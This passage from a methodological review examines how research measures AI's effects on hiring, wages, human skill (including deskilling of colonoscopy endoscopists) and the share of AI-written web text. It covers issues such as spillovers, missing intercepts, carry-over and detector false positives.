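If spillovers affect the two groups differently, some of that difference ends up in the estimate. Cui and colleagues think the spillovers were similar on Freelancer.com, because before the launch both groups wrote similarly tailored letters and had similar success. But freelancers with access sent about nine times as many bids per active week, and their average reputation score, which the site calculates from past work and reviews, was 0.77, against 0.59 for those without access. After the launch, employers gave reputation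 more weight in choosing whom to call back, which would have favoured the group with access even if none of its members had used the tool. Multiplying the gap in reputation by the increase in its weight gives about 0.2 percentage points, more than half of the estimated effect on callbacks. This figure is rough, because freelancers with good reputations were also more likely to have the tool, and some of reputation's extra weight may be an effect of the tool itself.

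Cui and colleagues found the spillovers by comparing the market before and after the launch. The link between tailoring and callbacks weakened by 52% overall, and the link between tailoring and job offers disappeared. The link to callbacks weakened by 70% for letters written with the tool and by 36% for letters written without it. Before the launch, a letter one standard deviation better tailored than average raised its author's chance of a callback by 0.5 percentage points. Afterwards, an equally well-tailored letter written without the tool raised it by about 0.3 points.

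Employers seem to have stopped trusting well-tailored letters in general, because they couldn't reliably tell who had made the effort. Employers who had hired on the site before the tool's launch discounted tailoring more than newcomers did (51% against 29%). Cui and colleagues found that the reward for tailoring had dropped at every level of tailoring, which would not have happened if the tool had only pushed most letters into a range where extra tailoring no longer matters.

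This part of the study has no control group, so anything else that changed in spring 2023 could have contributed. The decline appeared in the first month after the launch and persisted, which suggests the tool was the cause. But the baseline was not free of AI. The data begin seven weeks after ChatGPT's release, and "written without the tool" means only without the site's own tool, so some of those letters may have come from ChatGPT. The 52% therefore reflects a change from some AI use to more, and the full loss since 2022 could be larger.

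The share of jobs that led to an interview, a hire or a finished project didn't noticeably change, and neither did pay. As in the example with 10 jobs, the tool may have changed who got work without changing how much work there was. Cui and colleagues warn that other markets may adjust less smoothly. Freelancer.com limits how many bids people can send, and its employers can rely on reviews of past work, which first-time job seekers don't have.

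### Comparing occupations, and the missing intercept

Researchers who study a whole country's labour market seldom have records of who uses AI. Most of them compare occupations by AI exposure, a score for how much of an occupation's work AI could do. A copywriter scores high and a roofer scores low. They then apply difference-in-differences, with ChatGPT's release as the dividing line. In its simplest form the model is

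employment(o, t) = α(o) + δ(t) + β × exposure(o) × after(t) + error

Here α(o) captures permanent differences between occupations, δ(t) captures whatever affects all occupations alike at date t, and after(t) is 0 before the release and 1 from then on. The coefficient β measures how much more employment changed in exposed occupations than in others.

Suppose AI changes employment in each occupation by a + b × exposure, where a is the same for every occupation. The model recovers b but not a, because δ(t) absorbs a along with population growth, recessions and everything else that occupations share. Economists call this common effect the missing intercept. It would be positive if AI made goods cheaper and people spent the savings on all kinds of services, and negative if employers everywhere put off hiring until they knew what AI could do. If researchers find that employment fell 4 percentage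 points further in exposed occupations than in the rest, the result is equally consistent with AI having cut employment by 4% in exposed occupations and 0% in the rest, cut it by 10% and 6%, or raised it by 2% and 6%.

People who change occupation also complicate comparisons between occupations, because each of them counts twice. If two occupations have 100 workers each, and AI pushes 5 people out of the exposed one into jobs in the other, employment goes to 95 and 105. That is a gap of 10 points, although the same 200 people have jobs.

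Azar, Giné and Sanz-Espín (2026) state in *The Wage Effects of Generative AI* that their results are relative. They compared occupations at the 90th percentile of AI exposure with those at the 10th, in American industries such as finance and information. By 2025, median hourly wages had fallen 4.9% in the more exposed occupations relative to the less exposed ones, with no detectable difference in employment. If AI raised wages in all occupations by at least that much, workers in the more exposed occupations are no worse off than before.

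Studies of this type disagree even on the direction of the effect. Chen, Kane and colleagues (2025), in *The (Short-Term) Effects of Large Language Models on Unemployment and Earnings*, estimated that weekly earnings in more exposed American occupations rose by $89 relative to other occupations, in 2010 prices. They covered all industries, used a different exposure score and took earnings from a household survey. In April 2024, that survey changed how it records the highest earnings, which alone could have raised measured pay in well-paid, exposed occupations. *Who Uses AI?* (2026) proposes to test directly how much the choice of exposure score matters, by running one model on the same people with the same controls and changing only the score.

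Even the estimate of the relative effect depends on the assumption that exposed and less exposed occupations would have changed in the same way without AI. Chen and colleagues found that unemployment in the two groups was already changing differently before ChatGPT. They estimated a rise in unemployment of 1.2 percentage points with a standard difference-in-differences model, but the rise almost vanished when they reweighted the less exposed occupations to match the earlier path of the exposed ones.

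Reweighting helps less when another change affects the same occupations at the same time. *Nine Raters, One Index* (2025) reports that British job adverts fell by 10% for every 30 percentile points of AI exposure after ChatGPT's release. The decline appears with all nine sets of exposure ratings tested. But exposure has a correlation of 0.82 with how easily people can do a job from home, so the decline may be due as much to changes in remote work as to AI. Comparing the nine sets can't separate these explanations because they all rate office jobs as highly exposed.

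### Young workers in American payroll records

The best-known study of this kind, *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026), uses data from the American payroll company ADP. It follows between 3.5 and 5 million full-time workers a month, at a fixed set of firms, from January 2021 to June 2026, and sorts occupations into five groups by exposure to AI. Overall employment showed no sign of widespread job losses. Among workers aged 22 to 25, however, employment in the two most exposed groups fell by about 11% after November 2022, while in the other three it grew by about 10%. Young people's employment in the most exposed occupations was therefore 19% lower than if it had kept pace with the rest. In July 2025, the shortfall was 15%.

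The gap came from reduced hiring, as young workers in exposed occupations did not leave or lose their jobs any faster than others. Older workers in the same occupations had no comparable shortfall, which makes it harder to blame a general slump in a field such as software. However, a general slowdown in hiring would also hurt people starting their careers the most.

Asking whether exposed occupations "kept pace" uses less exposed young workers as the stand-in for a world without AI, but AI may have affected their employment too. Suppose some graduates who would have become programmers took less exposed jobs instead. Each of them would lower employment in the exposed group and raise it in the less exposed group. Employment of all 22- to 25-year-olds fell by only about 2%. If both groups would otherwise have fallen by that 2%, and the gap between them came entirely from people ending up in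 different occupations, exposed occupations would have lost about 9% of their young workers to other jobs, and no young person would be out of work because of AI. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found no meaningful change in how often workers moved between exposure groups, but someone who never got an exposed job in the first place would not count as having moved.

The most and least exposed occupations were also on different paths before ChatGPT. In a longer panel of firms, starting in 2018, young people's employment in the most exposed fifth of occupations rose by about 13 percentage points relative to the least exposed fifth between 2018–2019 and mid-2020, during the pandemic. This relative level has since fallen by about 30 points. The first 13 or so reversed the earlier rise, which was roughly gone by November 2022, and the remaining 17 came afterwards. Brynjolfsson and colleagues argue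 that a simple reversal should have stopped at the old level, whereas this decline has continued for more than three years, past the peak in interest rates. That is a good argument against a passing correction, but a weaker one against slow changes that also began around the pandemic, such as remote work or damage to young people's schooling.

The estimates in the table show how much such explanations might account for. Each estimate is the percentage-point change in employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the most exposed fifth of occupations, relative to the least exposed fifth, from November 2022 to June 2026. Standard errors are in brackets.

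| Occupational differences held constant | Firms observed since 2018 | Firms observed since 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| None | −17.9 (3.6) | −19.3 (3.3) |
| Sensitivity to interest rates | −17.8 (4.1) | −17.4 (3.8) |
| Remote work | −15.2 (4.6) | −18.5 (4.7) |
| Share of workers with a degree | −9.1 (5.3) | −5.9 (7.5) |
| All three | −8.0 (5.7) | −5.1 (7.5) |

Controlling for interest rates or remote work makes little difference, but controlling for education cuts the estimate by half or more and leaves it statistically uncertain. Which figure is closer to AI's effect depends on why education matters. If the pandemic left recent graduates less skilled, employers would have hired fewer of them even without AI, and researchers should hold education constant. If chatbots replace knowledge that people learn from books and lectures, a degree requirement is part of what makes an occupation vulnerable,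 and holding education constant removes some of the effect researchers want to measure. Brynjolfsson and colleagues treat the two figures as the ends of a range. More data of the same kind would not settle the question, because few exposed occupations lack graduates and no occupation in the least exposed fifth has more than 35% graduates.

One result points more specifically to AI. The researchers used records of requests to Anthropic's Claude to separate occupations in which people mostly hand over whole tasks from those in which they mostly work through tasks with the model. Young people's employment fell in occupations where handing over was common, but not in those where collaboration was. An explanation based on schooling or remote work would also have to account for that difference.

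ADP's clients also make up only part of the economy. Between 2022 and 2024, the gap between the most and least exposed occupations for young workers was about 2 points in a large government survey, compared with 13 in the payroll data. The two sources agree closely for professional, information and financial services and disagree most in education, health and public administration. Changes in how the government weights its survey explain some of the difference. Brynjolfsson and colleagues also suggest that young people may be finding jobs at firms outside the sample, which would be another case of one group gaining what another loses. They present their findings as descriptive and warn against reading them as the effect of AI.

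### Exposure and adoption

Exposure scores measure what work AI could do, but many people who do that work don't use AI. In *Beyond Exposure*, Lindenlaub, Oh and colleagues (2026) compared prominent exposure scores with a representative survey of German employees. Exposure alone explained only 14% of the variation between occupations in how many people used AI. They attribute this to employers adopting AI where it is profitable. If a worker is productive relative to their wage, AI that can do the work may still not be worth its cost. An index that takes these costs into account explained almost 60% of the variation, and differed substantially from exposure scores for about 30% of workers.

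If AI affects only the people who use it, a weak link between exposure and use dilutes the estimate, much as contamination does in a trial. Chen and colleagues therefore describe their result as close to an "intent-to-treat" effect, meaning the effect of offering people a treatment, whether or not they take it up.

When some people in a trial don't follow their assignment to use or avoid AI, researchers can correct for this by dividing the estimated effect by the difference in AI use between the groups. The same correction works across occupations only if exposure to AI affects jobs solely through AI use by the people in those occupations. Spillovers violate that condition. For example, an illustrator may lose clients who now generate their own pictures, yet a survey of AI use would count the illustrator as a non-user. Lindenlaub and colleagues make a strong case against using exposure to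 measure who uses AI, but exposure may still be better than use for measuring whose work other people's AI might replace.

### Adopters and non-adopters in Denmark

Researchers who can see which workers have adopted AI can compare people within one occupation, which avoids most of the problems of comparing copywriters with roofers. Humlum and Vestergaard (2026), in *Still Waters, Rapid Currents*, did this in Denmark. In late 2024 they surveyed 25,000 workers at 7,000 workplaces in 11 highly exposed occupations, including software developers, journalists, teachers and office clerks. They linked the answers to official monthly records of each person's pay and hours up to December 2024.

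Humlum and Vestergaard compared how earnings and hours had changed since November 2022 for chatbot users and non-users. They found effects close to zero and could rule out average effects larger than 2%, even for people who used chatbots every day or reported saving more than an hour a day. Users whose employers encouraged chatbots did earn about 9% more than similar non-users, and other users about 4% more, but the same people had been earning more before ChatGPT existed. The method could detect changes, since it showed that users had become more likely than non-users to move into new occupations.

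They also compared workplaces that encouraged chatbots with workplaces that didn't. Early-career employment in exposed occupations had fallen in Denmark too, but it fell no faster where chatbots were encouraged. The two kinds of workplace were otherwise much alike. Firms' age, size and other observable traits explained only 1.3% of the differences in policy within an occupation. However, many workers used chatbots without encouragement. Where employers had taken no initiative at all, 41% of workers had used chatbots for work and 7% used them daily, compared with 76% and 18% where employers encouraged it. The comparison therefore measures the added effect of encouragement, not the full effect of chatbots. If encouragement affects pay and hours only by getting more people to use chatbots, ruling out a 2% effect of encouragement rules out an effect of use larger than about 6% (2% divided by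 0.35, the difference in the share of workers who had used chatbots).

The comparison of individuals also leaves out anyone whom AI had already pushed out of the 11 occupations, because Humlum and Vestergaard sampled people who were working in them in 2024. To look for such losses, they separately followed people who had held these jobs before chatbots arrived, grouping them by what their employers later did.

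Within an occupation, the missing intercept is the effect AI has on users and non-users alike. Humlum and Vestergaard use the term and describe how this effect could bias their results in either direction. Adopting firms might grow by hiring workers away from competitors, which would make adoption look better for employment than it is. Alternatively, both adopters and non-adopters might cut hiring because they expect AI to do the work soon, which would hide a real effect.

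The study looked for spillovers to non-users in four ways. Non-users at workplaces that encouraged chatbots fared about the same as non-users elsewhere. The 11 occupations studied kept a steady 20% share of the country's total earnings and hours. Almost no non-users thought that chatbots had affected their pay. Finally, in the study's model of the labour market, adopters affect non-adopters only if adopters' own pay or hiring changes, and neither had changed.

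These checks make a large spillover on Danish pay before 2025 unlikely, but they don't rule one out. A steady share of the national total can't reveal a change that affected the whole economy. The model covers effects that run through adopters' pay and hiring, but leaves out firms that hire less because they expect AI to improve. Some spillovers had begun without affecting pay. Among teachers who had never used a chatbot, 10% reported extra work because of AI, mostly checking and responding to what their students did with it. Those students were not in the survey, so comparing teachers who use AI with those who don't would not have picked up their effect.

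The Danish and American results can be reconciled because the two studies make different comparisons. Brynjolfsson and colleagues compare occupations, so their 19% includes any change that affected exposed occupations as a whole, whether or not AI caused it. Humlum and Vestergaard compare people and workplaces within occupations, so their method excludes any change that affected a whole occupation. If AI had led every employer of junior programmers to hire fewer of them, including employers who had not adopted it, the American method would show a gap and the Danish one would not. The same results would appear if AI had done nothing and something else had hurt exposed occupations. The dates also matter, because the Danish records end in December 2024 and the American shortfall has kept growing since.

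Researchers can make some progress by comparing whole markets that differ in AI use. Brynjolfsson and colleagues made a simple comparison of American states. Young people's employment in the fifth of occupations most exposed to AI fell by about 19% in the states that use Claude most relative to the size of their workforce, and it fell least in the states that use it least. Such a comparison captures spillovers between people in the same state. But heavy-use states may differ in other ways, such as how many technology firms they have, and the comparison still misses any effect AI has on the country as a whole. To measure that effect, researchers would need a comparable economy without AI, or one that a ban, an outage or a delayed release had kept from using AI for long enough to make a measurable difference.

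## Changes in human skill that remain when AI is switched off

A doctor who switches off an AI tool for a morning may not work as well as before the tool arrived. People who rely on AI for months get less practice, but those who study its output may learn from it. Either way, their unaided work is a poor substitute for the work of someone who never used AI, even in a control group where everyone follows the rules.

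Let Y(d, h) be a person's performance, where d is 1 if they are using AI now and h is 1 if they have used it regularly in the past. The full effect of becoming an AI user is

Y(1, 1) − Y(0, 0) = [Y(1, 1) − Y(0, 1)] + [Y(0, 1) − Y(0, 0)]

A trial that gives regular users AI on some tasks and withholds it on others measures how much AI helps them now, but not how past use has changed their unaided skill. Suppose someone would score 60 on a test if they had never used AI, and scores 70 with AI after a year of using it, a gain of 10 points. If the year of use has lowered their unaided score to 54, the trial overstates the gain as 16 points. If AI has taught them enough to score 66 without it, the trial understates the gain as 4 points.

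The 16-point figure measures what a hospital would lose in a computer failure. To know whether AI has improved its care since it bought the software, the hospital needs the 10-point figure, which it can calculate only if it knows how well its doctors worked before.

### Polyp detection in Poland

The most prominent evidence that AI can weaken unaided skill comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor, the endoscopist, examines the bowel with a camera. Detection software marks possible polyps on the screen as the camera moves. A common measure of an endoscopist's work is the adenoma detection rate, the share of examinations in which the endoscopist finds at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer.

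Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied four Polish centres that introduced such software in late 2021. The centres were taking part in a randomised trial in which the AI switched on or off according to the date, so doctors who used it on some days worked unaided on others. The researchers compared these unaided examinations with those from the three months before the software arrived. They excluded the first 100 examinations at each centre after the software was introduced. The same 19 endoscopists worked in both periods, and each had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

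They found adenomas in 226 of 795 unaided examinations (28.4%) before the software arrived and in 145 of 648 (22.4%) afterwards. The confidence interval for this 6-percentage-point fall runs from 1.6 to 10.5 points, and adjusting for patients' age and sex barely changed the estimate.

The study had no comparison group of endoscopists working without the software over the same months, so anything else that changed that winter could have caused the fall. Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme on 1 January 2022, which freed the centres to take more patients from their waiting lists. Examinations in the study rose from 795 in the first period to 1,382 in the second, including those done with AI. In the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to observational study looking at detection rate of precancerous growths*, Venet Osmani of Queen Mary University of London suggested that the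 heavier workload might have left doctors tired or short of time. *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy* (Zhou, 2025) notes that the study did not report how long doctors spent inspecting the bowel, which would have helped to test that idea.

Chance may also have played a part. The centre with the highest initial rate, 39.7%, had the largest fall, 12.1 points. Budzyń and colleagues acknowledge that an unusually good three months followed by ordinary ones would produce this pattern.

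Osmani also doubted that doctors with an average of 27 years' experience could lose a skill in three months, and thought they might have changed their habits instead. In a letter with the same title as the study, Van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) similarly suggest that if software reliably spots polyps, doctors may pay less attention to spotting them and more to exposing hidden parts of the bowel wall. Whether doctors have lost a skill or just look less carefully on days without AI matters for training them, but less for choosing a baseline, because either change makes them equally misleading stand-ins for doctors in 2020.

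In *Augmentation or erosion?*, Sánchez (2026) appraised nine main studies of AI in medical diagnosis, of which only the Polish study examined unaided skill after AI use. Sánchez concludes that such evidence does not establish how large or lasting the effect is.

### Two baselines for one detection rate

The Polish centres found adenomas in 186 of 734 examinations (25.3%) on days when the software was on. Whether that counts as an improvement depends on the unaided rate used for comparison.

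| Unaided baseline | Unaided rate | Rate with AI | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same months, software off | 22.4% | 25.3% | +2.9 points |
| Before the software arrived | 28.4% | 25.3% | −3.1 points |

A trial that began after the software arrived would produce only the first row, in which AI appears to help. The second row suggests that patients were better off before the software arrived. The two rows differ by 6 points, which is the fall in unaided detection.

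Both differences could be due to chance, since their rough 95% intervals include zero (−1.5 to 7.5 points for the first and −7.5 to 1.4 for the second). The first compares examinations from the same months, but the second could also be explained by anything else that might have caused the fall, such as the change in workload.

Budzyń and colleagues suggest that earlier trials may have exaggerated the benefit of AI because doctors in the control groups had become worse at working unaided after using it. Zhou cites a pooled analysis of 44 trials in which the detection rate was 36.7% without AI and 44.7% with it. If using AI had lowered the unaided rate by 6 points in every trial, only 2 of the 8 points would be an improvement on care before AI. But Zhou finds the suggestion hard to support without checking whether the doctors who worked unaided in each trial had already used AI.

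### The Norwegian trial

*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) followed 13 endoscopists at three Norwegian clinics between November 2021 and June 2025. Each worked first without detection software, then with it, then without it again. The trial covered 5,013 colonoscopies and measured the share in which the doctor found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres.

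| Endoscopists | Before AI | With AI | After AI was removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Less experienced (7) | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Experienced (6) | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

The less experienced group, who had each done between 100 and 1,000 colonoscopies, found more polyps with the software on. After it was switched off, their rate stayed 4.4 points above its starting level, but a change in who did the examinations, rather than learning, could account for nearly all of this increase. The three endoscopists with the lowest starting rates did only 56 of the group's 476 examinations in the last phase. If all seven had kept their starting rates, this change alone would have raised the group's rate to 35.8%. In the trial's statistical model, which allows for differences between endoscopists, there was almost no change. The odds of finding a polyp in the last phase were 1.03 times those in the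 first, with an interval from 0.79 to 1.34.

For experienced endoscopists, the corresponding ratio was 0.93 (interval 0.76 to 1.12). The Polish study's adjusted ratio of 0.69 falls below that interval, so a lasting loss of that size looks unlikely in Norway. However, the Polish estimate also has a wide interval (0.53 to 0.89).

Both results could be right. The Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, whereas the Norwegians had stopped. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that any loss of skill may fade once doctors stop using the software. If so, a trial in which doctors alternate between AI and no AI would measure their unaided skill when it is lowest.

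The Norwegian trial has gaps too. Its experienced endoscopists gained nothing from the software, possibly because they paid it little attention. If they didn't rely on it, they had little to lose when it was removed. In the less experienced group, an average of 17 months separated the first phase from the last, long enough for improvement from ordinary practice to hide a loss of skill. The trial counted only polyps of 5 millimetres or more, so it would not have detected doctors missing more of the smallest ones. Like the Polish study, it had no comparison group that went without AI throughout.

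There is also some evidence that people can learn from using AI. *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025) reports that Polish trainees taught with detection software later did better on quality measures when working independently. The study evaluated only six endoscopists, too few to separate the effect of their training from differences in talent.

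### Experiments with brief AI help

Randomised experiments are less open to such rival explanations. *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) reports three of them, run online with 1,222 Americans. All participants took a final test without AI, and each session lasted about 15 minutes.

In the first experiment, participants worked on 15 fraction problems. For the first 12, the AI group had GPT-5 in a sidebar, already loaded with each problem and its solution, so they could get the answer just by typing "answer?". The assistant then disappeared without warning, and everyone did the last three problems alone. Participants could skip any problem. Since wrong answers carried no penalty and pay didn't depend on the score, the researchers treated skipping as a sign of giving up.

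The table gives results for the final three problems in each experiment. Cohen's d is the difference between the groups divided by the standard deviation, and a negative value means the AI group scored lower.

| Task (people analysed) | Solved: AI group / controls | d | Skipped: AI group / controls | d |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fractions, first experiment (305) | 57% / 74% | −0.45 | 20% / 11% | 0.27 |
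| Fractions, second experiment (585) | 71% / 77% | −0.20 | 10% / 7% | 0.10 |
| Reading comprehension (168) | 76% / 89% | −0.42 | 8% / 1% | 0.42 |

The first experiment had a flaw that made AI look more harmful. Liu and colleagues excluded people who solved fewer than three of the first 12 problems, to remove anyone who couldn't do basic fractions, but people in the AI group could pass by copying answers. After all exclusions, 185 of 191 people remained in the AI group and only 120 of 163 in the control group, so the control group lost many more of its weakest members.

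In the second experiment, the researchers gave everyone three easy problems without AI at the start and used the results to exclude about 12% of each group from the analysis. The effect on solving shrank by more than half but remained statistically significant, while the difference in skipping could easily have been due to chance. The reading experiment, which also tested people before giving them AI, found clear differences in both solving and skipping.

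In the second experiment, 61% of the AI group said they had mainly asked for answers. Those participants solved 65% of the final problems, compared with 76% for people who had asked for hints or explanations and 77% for the controls. These groups had done about equally well at the start. But participants chose how to use the assistant, so people less willing to make an effort may have been more likely to ask for answers.

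The controls had also worked through 11 or 12 fraction problems unaided while the AI group had help, so part of the gap may reflect practice that AI users missed rather than skill they lost. Liu and colleagues tested people immediately afterwards and don't know whether the effect lasts for hours or days. The study provides strong evidence about people who have just stopped using AI, but weak evidence about the effects of a year of daily use.

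### Carry-over and washout

Because people differ so much in ability, researchers often compare each person's work with AI to the same person's work without it, as METR did with its developers. In the simplest crossover design, half the participants start with AI and half without, then they swap. Any effect of the first period that lingers into the second is called carry-over.

Liu and Zhang (2026), in *Analyzing Within-Subject Experiments*, work out how carry-over changes the result. If τ is the average effect of AI, comparing the groups gives

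first period: τ

second period: τ + δ

average of the two periods: τ + δ/2

Here δ is the average carry-over among people who started without AI, minus the average among those who started with it. Suppose AI adds 10 points, and people who have just used it do 6 points worse on their own, which is about the gap in the second fractions experiment. If starting without AI has no lasting effect, δ = 0 − (−6) = 6. The first period gives the correct estimate of 10 points, the second gives 16, and the average is 13. If using AI instead makes people 6 points better on their own because they learn from it, the second period gives 4 points and the average is 7.

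Carry-over does not bias the average when it is the same in both groups. For example, if everyone improves equally by practising in the first period, δ is zero.

Researchers often test whether the two periods give significantly different results, and combine them if not. Liu and Zhang show that under plausible conditions this test is less likely to detect carry-over than the first period alone is to detect an AI effect of the same size. They took data from a survey experiment with about 450 people and lowered one group's second-period answers by 0.2 points on a three-point scale, but the test still found no significant difference. They recommend that researchers argue from the subject matter that carry-over should be equal, and report how large δ would have to be to overturn their conclusion. In the 13-point example, δ would have to reach 26 points before the estimated benefit disappeared.

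Researchers can also try to prevent carry-over with a washout period, a break between the two conditions. *A Primer on Digital Health N-of-1 Studies and Single-Case Designs* (2026) describes the break's purpose as letting the effect dissipate until the outcome returns to baseline. This suits a drug that leaves the blood within days, but *Principled analysis of crossover designs* (2025) warns that effects may outlast a washout when people learn or adapt. In studies of AI, participants may also keep using chatbots at home during the break, which would continue their exposure to AI.

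*Ground Truth Bias in AI-Assisted Medical Annotation* (Baltay, Ilcsik and Borbély, 2026) reports a crossover study in which 51 Hungarian secondary-school students looked for signs of arthritis in 50 knee X-rays, once with AI and once without, in random order. A 28-day break between sessions, called a washout, was meant to let any effect of the first session fade. The test for carry-over was not significant (p = 0.554), but with so few participants this is weak evidence that there was none. Another 17 students missed the second session, and longer breaks increase the risk of such dropout.

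The study also had a comparison that needs no washout. In the AI session, students recorded their own diagnosis of each X-ray before seeing the AI's, and could then change it. Comparing the two answers isolates the effect of seeing the AI's output, although a student who knows help is coming may put less effort into the first answer.

A perfect washout only returns people to the state in which they joined the study. If they were already regular AI users, researchers are still measuring Y(0, 1), not Y(0, 0). To learn how much past use has changed people's skills, researchers need measurements from before those people started using AI, or from a comparable group that never used it. Van de Sande and colleagues want hospitals to track performance with and without AI as separate indicators, and to schedule periods of work with AI switched off. Hospitals that began this before adopting AI would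 have the missing baseline. Hospitals that begin later can still see whether unaided skill is changing, but not how much it had changed before they began tracking it.

### Human scores for judging AI models

To judge whether a model has reached human level, evaluators give people the same test. The answer depends on how AI has changed those people's skills and whether they can use it during the test. A person might score 60 if they had never used AI, 54 unaided after a year of relying on it, and 70 with its help. A model that scores 58 would outperform that person only if they had relied on AI for a year and took the test without it.

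Some evaluations compare AI systems with people who can also use AI. *AppSci-Bench* (2026), which tests whether models can build AI agents for business tasks, describes its human scores as an effort to address the shortage of "non-AI baselines", but it allowed its human participants to use Claude Code with Opus 4.8. Its agent scored below the better of two human attempts on most tasks, so it lost to a person directing another AI. *AgentDS Technical Report* (2026) openly makes this kind of comparison, ranking AI systems working alone against 29 teams in a data science competition that allowed any AI tool. A low rank there is evidence that people still add something to AI, but it doesn't show whether the system would beat people working without AI.

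*TasteVal* (2026) tests how well models choose and interpret experiments. To isolate this skill, the evaluators gave 24 human experts the same AI coding assistant as the models but did not let them use AI to design experiments or interpret the results. They also paid each expert to spend 4 to 16 hours reading about the field beforehand, which should help anyone whose knowledge was out of date. At least two experts attempted each task, and the best attempt became the human score, which sets a higher bar than an average would.

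The same ambiguity affects safety policy. AI companies and governments set capability thresholds, which are levels of ability at which a model calls for extra precautions. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* notes that many thresholds refer to increasing human capabilities or automating expert work without specifying whether the humans already have AI. If they do, each new model is measured against a stronger baseline, and a series of small improvements could greatly increase what people can do without any single model appearing to reach a threshold.

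Recent recommendations mostly concern who takes the test and under what conditions. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026) proposes giving people the same instructions and tools as the AI system, and recruiting a demographically representative sample of adults with at least upper secondary education. *From Human-Level AI Tales to AI Leveling Human Scales* (2026) criticises the common practice of testing whoever is easy to recruit, such as graduate students. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for tests of chemical and biological capabilities, asks evaluators to state how many people took part, their qualifications, how they were recruited, and any important differences between their test conditions and the AI's.

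A representative sample of adults in 2026 includes many regular AI users, so even a well-run test may measure skills that AI has already changed. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* recommends asking participants about their experience with AI, which would let evaluators report scores for regular users and non-users separately. Non-users will become fewer and probably less typical. People tested before 2022 had no chatbot habit, but models may since have trained on the questions they answered.

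## Measuring AI text when human writing is changing too

People who regularly use AI may also write differently when they write without it. This makes it harder to estimate how much of the text on the web, in journals or in newspapers comes from AI. Researchers can't see how a text was written, so they look for traces of AI in its wording. To turn these traces into an estimate, they need to know how often the same traces occur in human text, which most measure in samples from before 2022. If people have since begun to write more like chatbots, those samples don't represent current human writing and the estimate will be wrong.

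### Correcting a detector's count

A detector is a program that labels text as human or AI-written. Its sensitivity is the share of AI text it flags, and its specificity is the share of human text it correctly leaves unflagged. If a share P of all texts comes from AI, the detector correctly flags P × sensitivity of the texts and wrongly flags (1 − P) × (1 − specificity) of them. Setting the sum of the two equal to the flagged share and solving for P gives

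true share = (flagged share + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

Suppose a detector with 90% sensitivity flags 25% of a collection. If its specificity is 99%, the true share of AI text is 0.24 / 0.89 = 27.0%, which is higher than the flagged share because the AI texts it missed outnumber the human texts it wrongly flagged. If its specificity is 95%, the true share is 0.20 / 0.85 = 23.5%. If its specificity is 75%, the true share is zero, because false positives alone would account for every flag.

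Researchers can measure a detector's sensitivity on AI text they generate themselves. They need human text to measure specificity, and the result depends heavily on which detector and which text they choose. *Style as a Confound* (Park, Jeong and Kim, 2026) tested 13 detectors on academic manuscripts that non-native English speakers had sent to a professional editing service between 2018 and 2022. The share of manuscripts wrongly flagged as AI-written ranged from 0% to 100%. Every detector ran with its standard settings, which may suit some kinds of writing much better than others.

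Park and colleagues compared each author's original manuscript with a human editor's revision, so the style changed while the author and topic stayed the same. The editing service let its editors use AI only to catch mechanical errors such as bad punctuation. After editing, the false-positive rate of one detector, Fast-DetectGPT, rose from 25.2% to 31.6%, while that of another detector, MAGE, fell from 16.7% to 7.6%. A change in human style can therefore move a detector's false-positive rate by several percentage points in either direction, even if AI wrote none of the text.

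Measuring specificity on recent text would capture such changes, but only if researchers knew that people had written the text without AI. *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity* (2026) reports that two commercial detectors flagged none of a set of published abstracts from 2013 to 2015, but flagged 14.9% and 8.9% of abstracts from 2023 to 2025. The flags could be false alarms caused by a newer style of writing, or they could be correct detections of AI use.

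### The October 2026 web study

The most thorough attempt to handle these errors is a study of the public web by Visokay, Pan and colleagues (2026), *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content*. They sampled 5.1 million pages from 71 snapshots that Common Crawl, a public web archive, took between January 2019 and August 2026. They included only pages with at least 500 characters of main text, which excludes most social media posts.

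Visokay and colleagues estimate that 24% of pages contained AI-generated or AI-edited text in August 2026, with an interval of 22.9% to 24.4%. The share grew by 4.6 percentage points a year between February 2023 and January 2025, and by 8.1 points a year since then. These figures cover all pages online at a given date, including pages that people wrote long ago, so the share among new pages is probably higher. They cite an estimate by Dolezal and colleagues that about 35% of new English-language pages were AI-generated or AI-assisted by mid-2025.

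The share also depends on the kind of site. The researchers sorted sites into six tiers by how many other sites link to them, giving more weight to links from widely linked sites. The most central tier includes WordPress.org, the Internet Archive and the European Union's site. The least central tiers are mostly personal pages, local organisations and small businesses, such as a dog-walking service in Louisville.

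| Pages, August 2026 | Share with AI text |
|---|---|
| Most central tier | 11.6% |
| Least central tier | 27.5% |
| .com sites | 29.5% |
| .gov sites | 5.8% |
| English only | 32.8% |
| No English | 17.0% |

The two least central tiers contain 70.5% of pages and account for about 79% of the increase since December 2021.

Visokay and colleagues measured false positives on the 30 snapshots from before 2022, assuming that those pages contained almost no AI text. They had set their main detector, an open model from Pangram, to flag 1% of human text in a standard test collection. It flagged 4.5% of the English-only pages in these snapshots and 28.5% of the pages that mixed English with another language. The false positives clustered within sites, which suggests that page templates were triggering the detector. Results from Pangram's newer commercial detector supported this explanation. It flagged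 only 2 of 20,100 older pages, and neither was among the 1,593 that the open model had flagged.

The old pages also show that false alarms do not explain the difference between central and peripheral sites. On English-only pages from before 2022, the main detector wrongly flagged 7.9% in the most central tier and 2.7% in the least central. Uncorrected false alarms would therefore have made central sites appear to use more AI than peripheral ones, but the study found that they used less.

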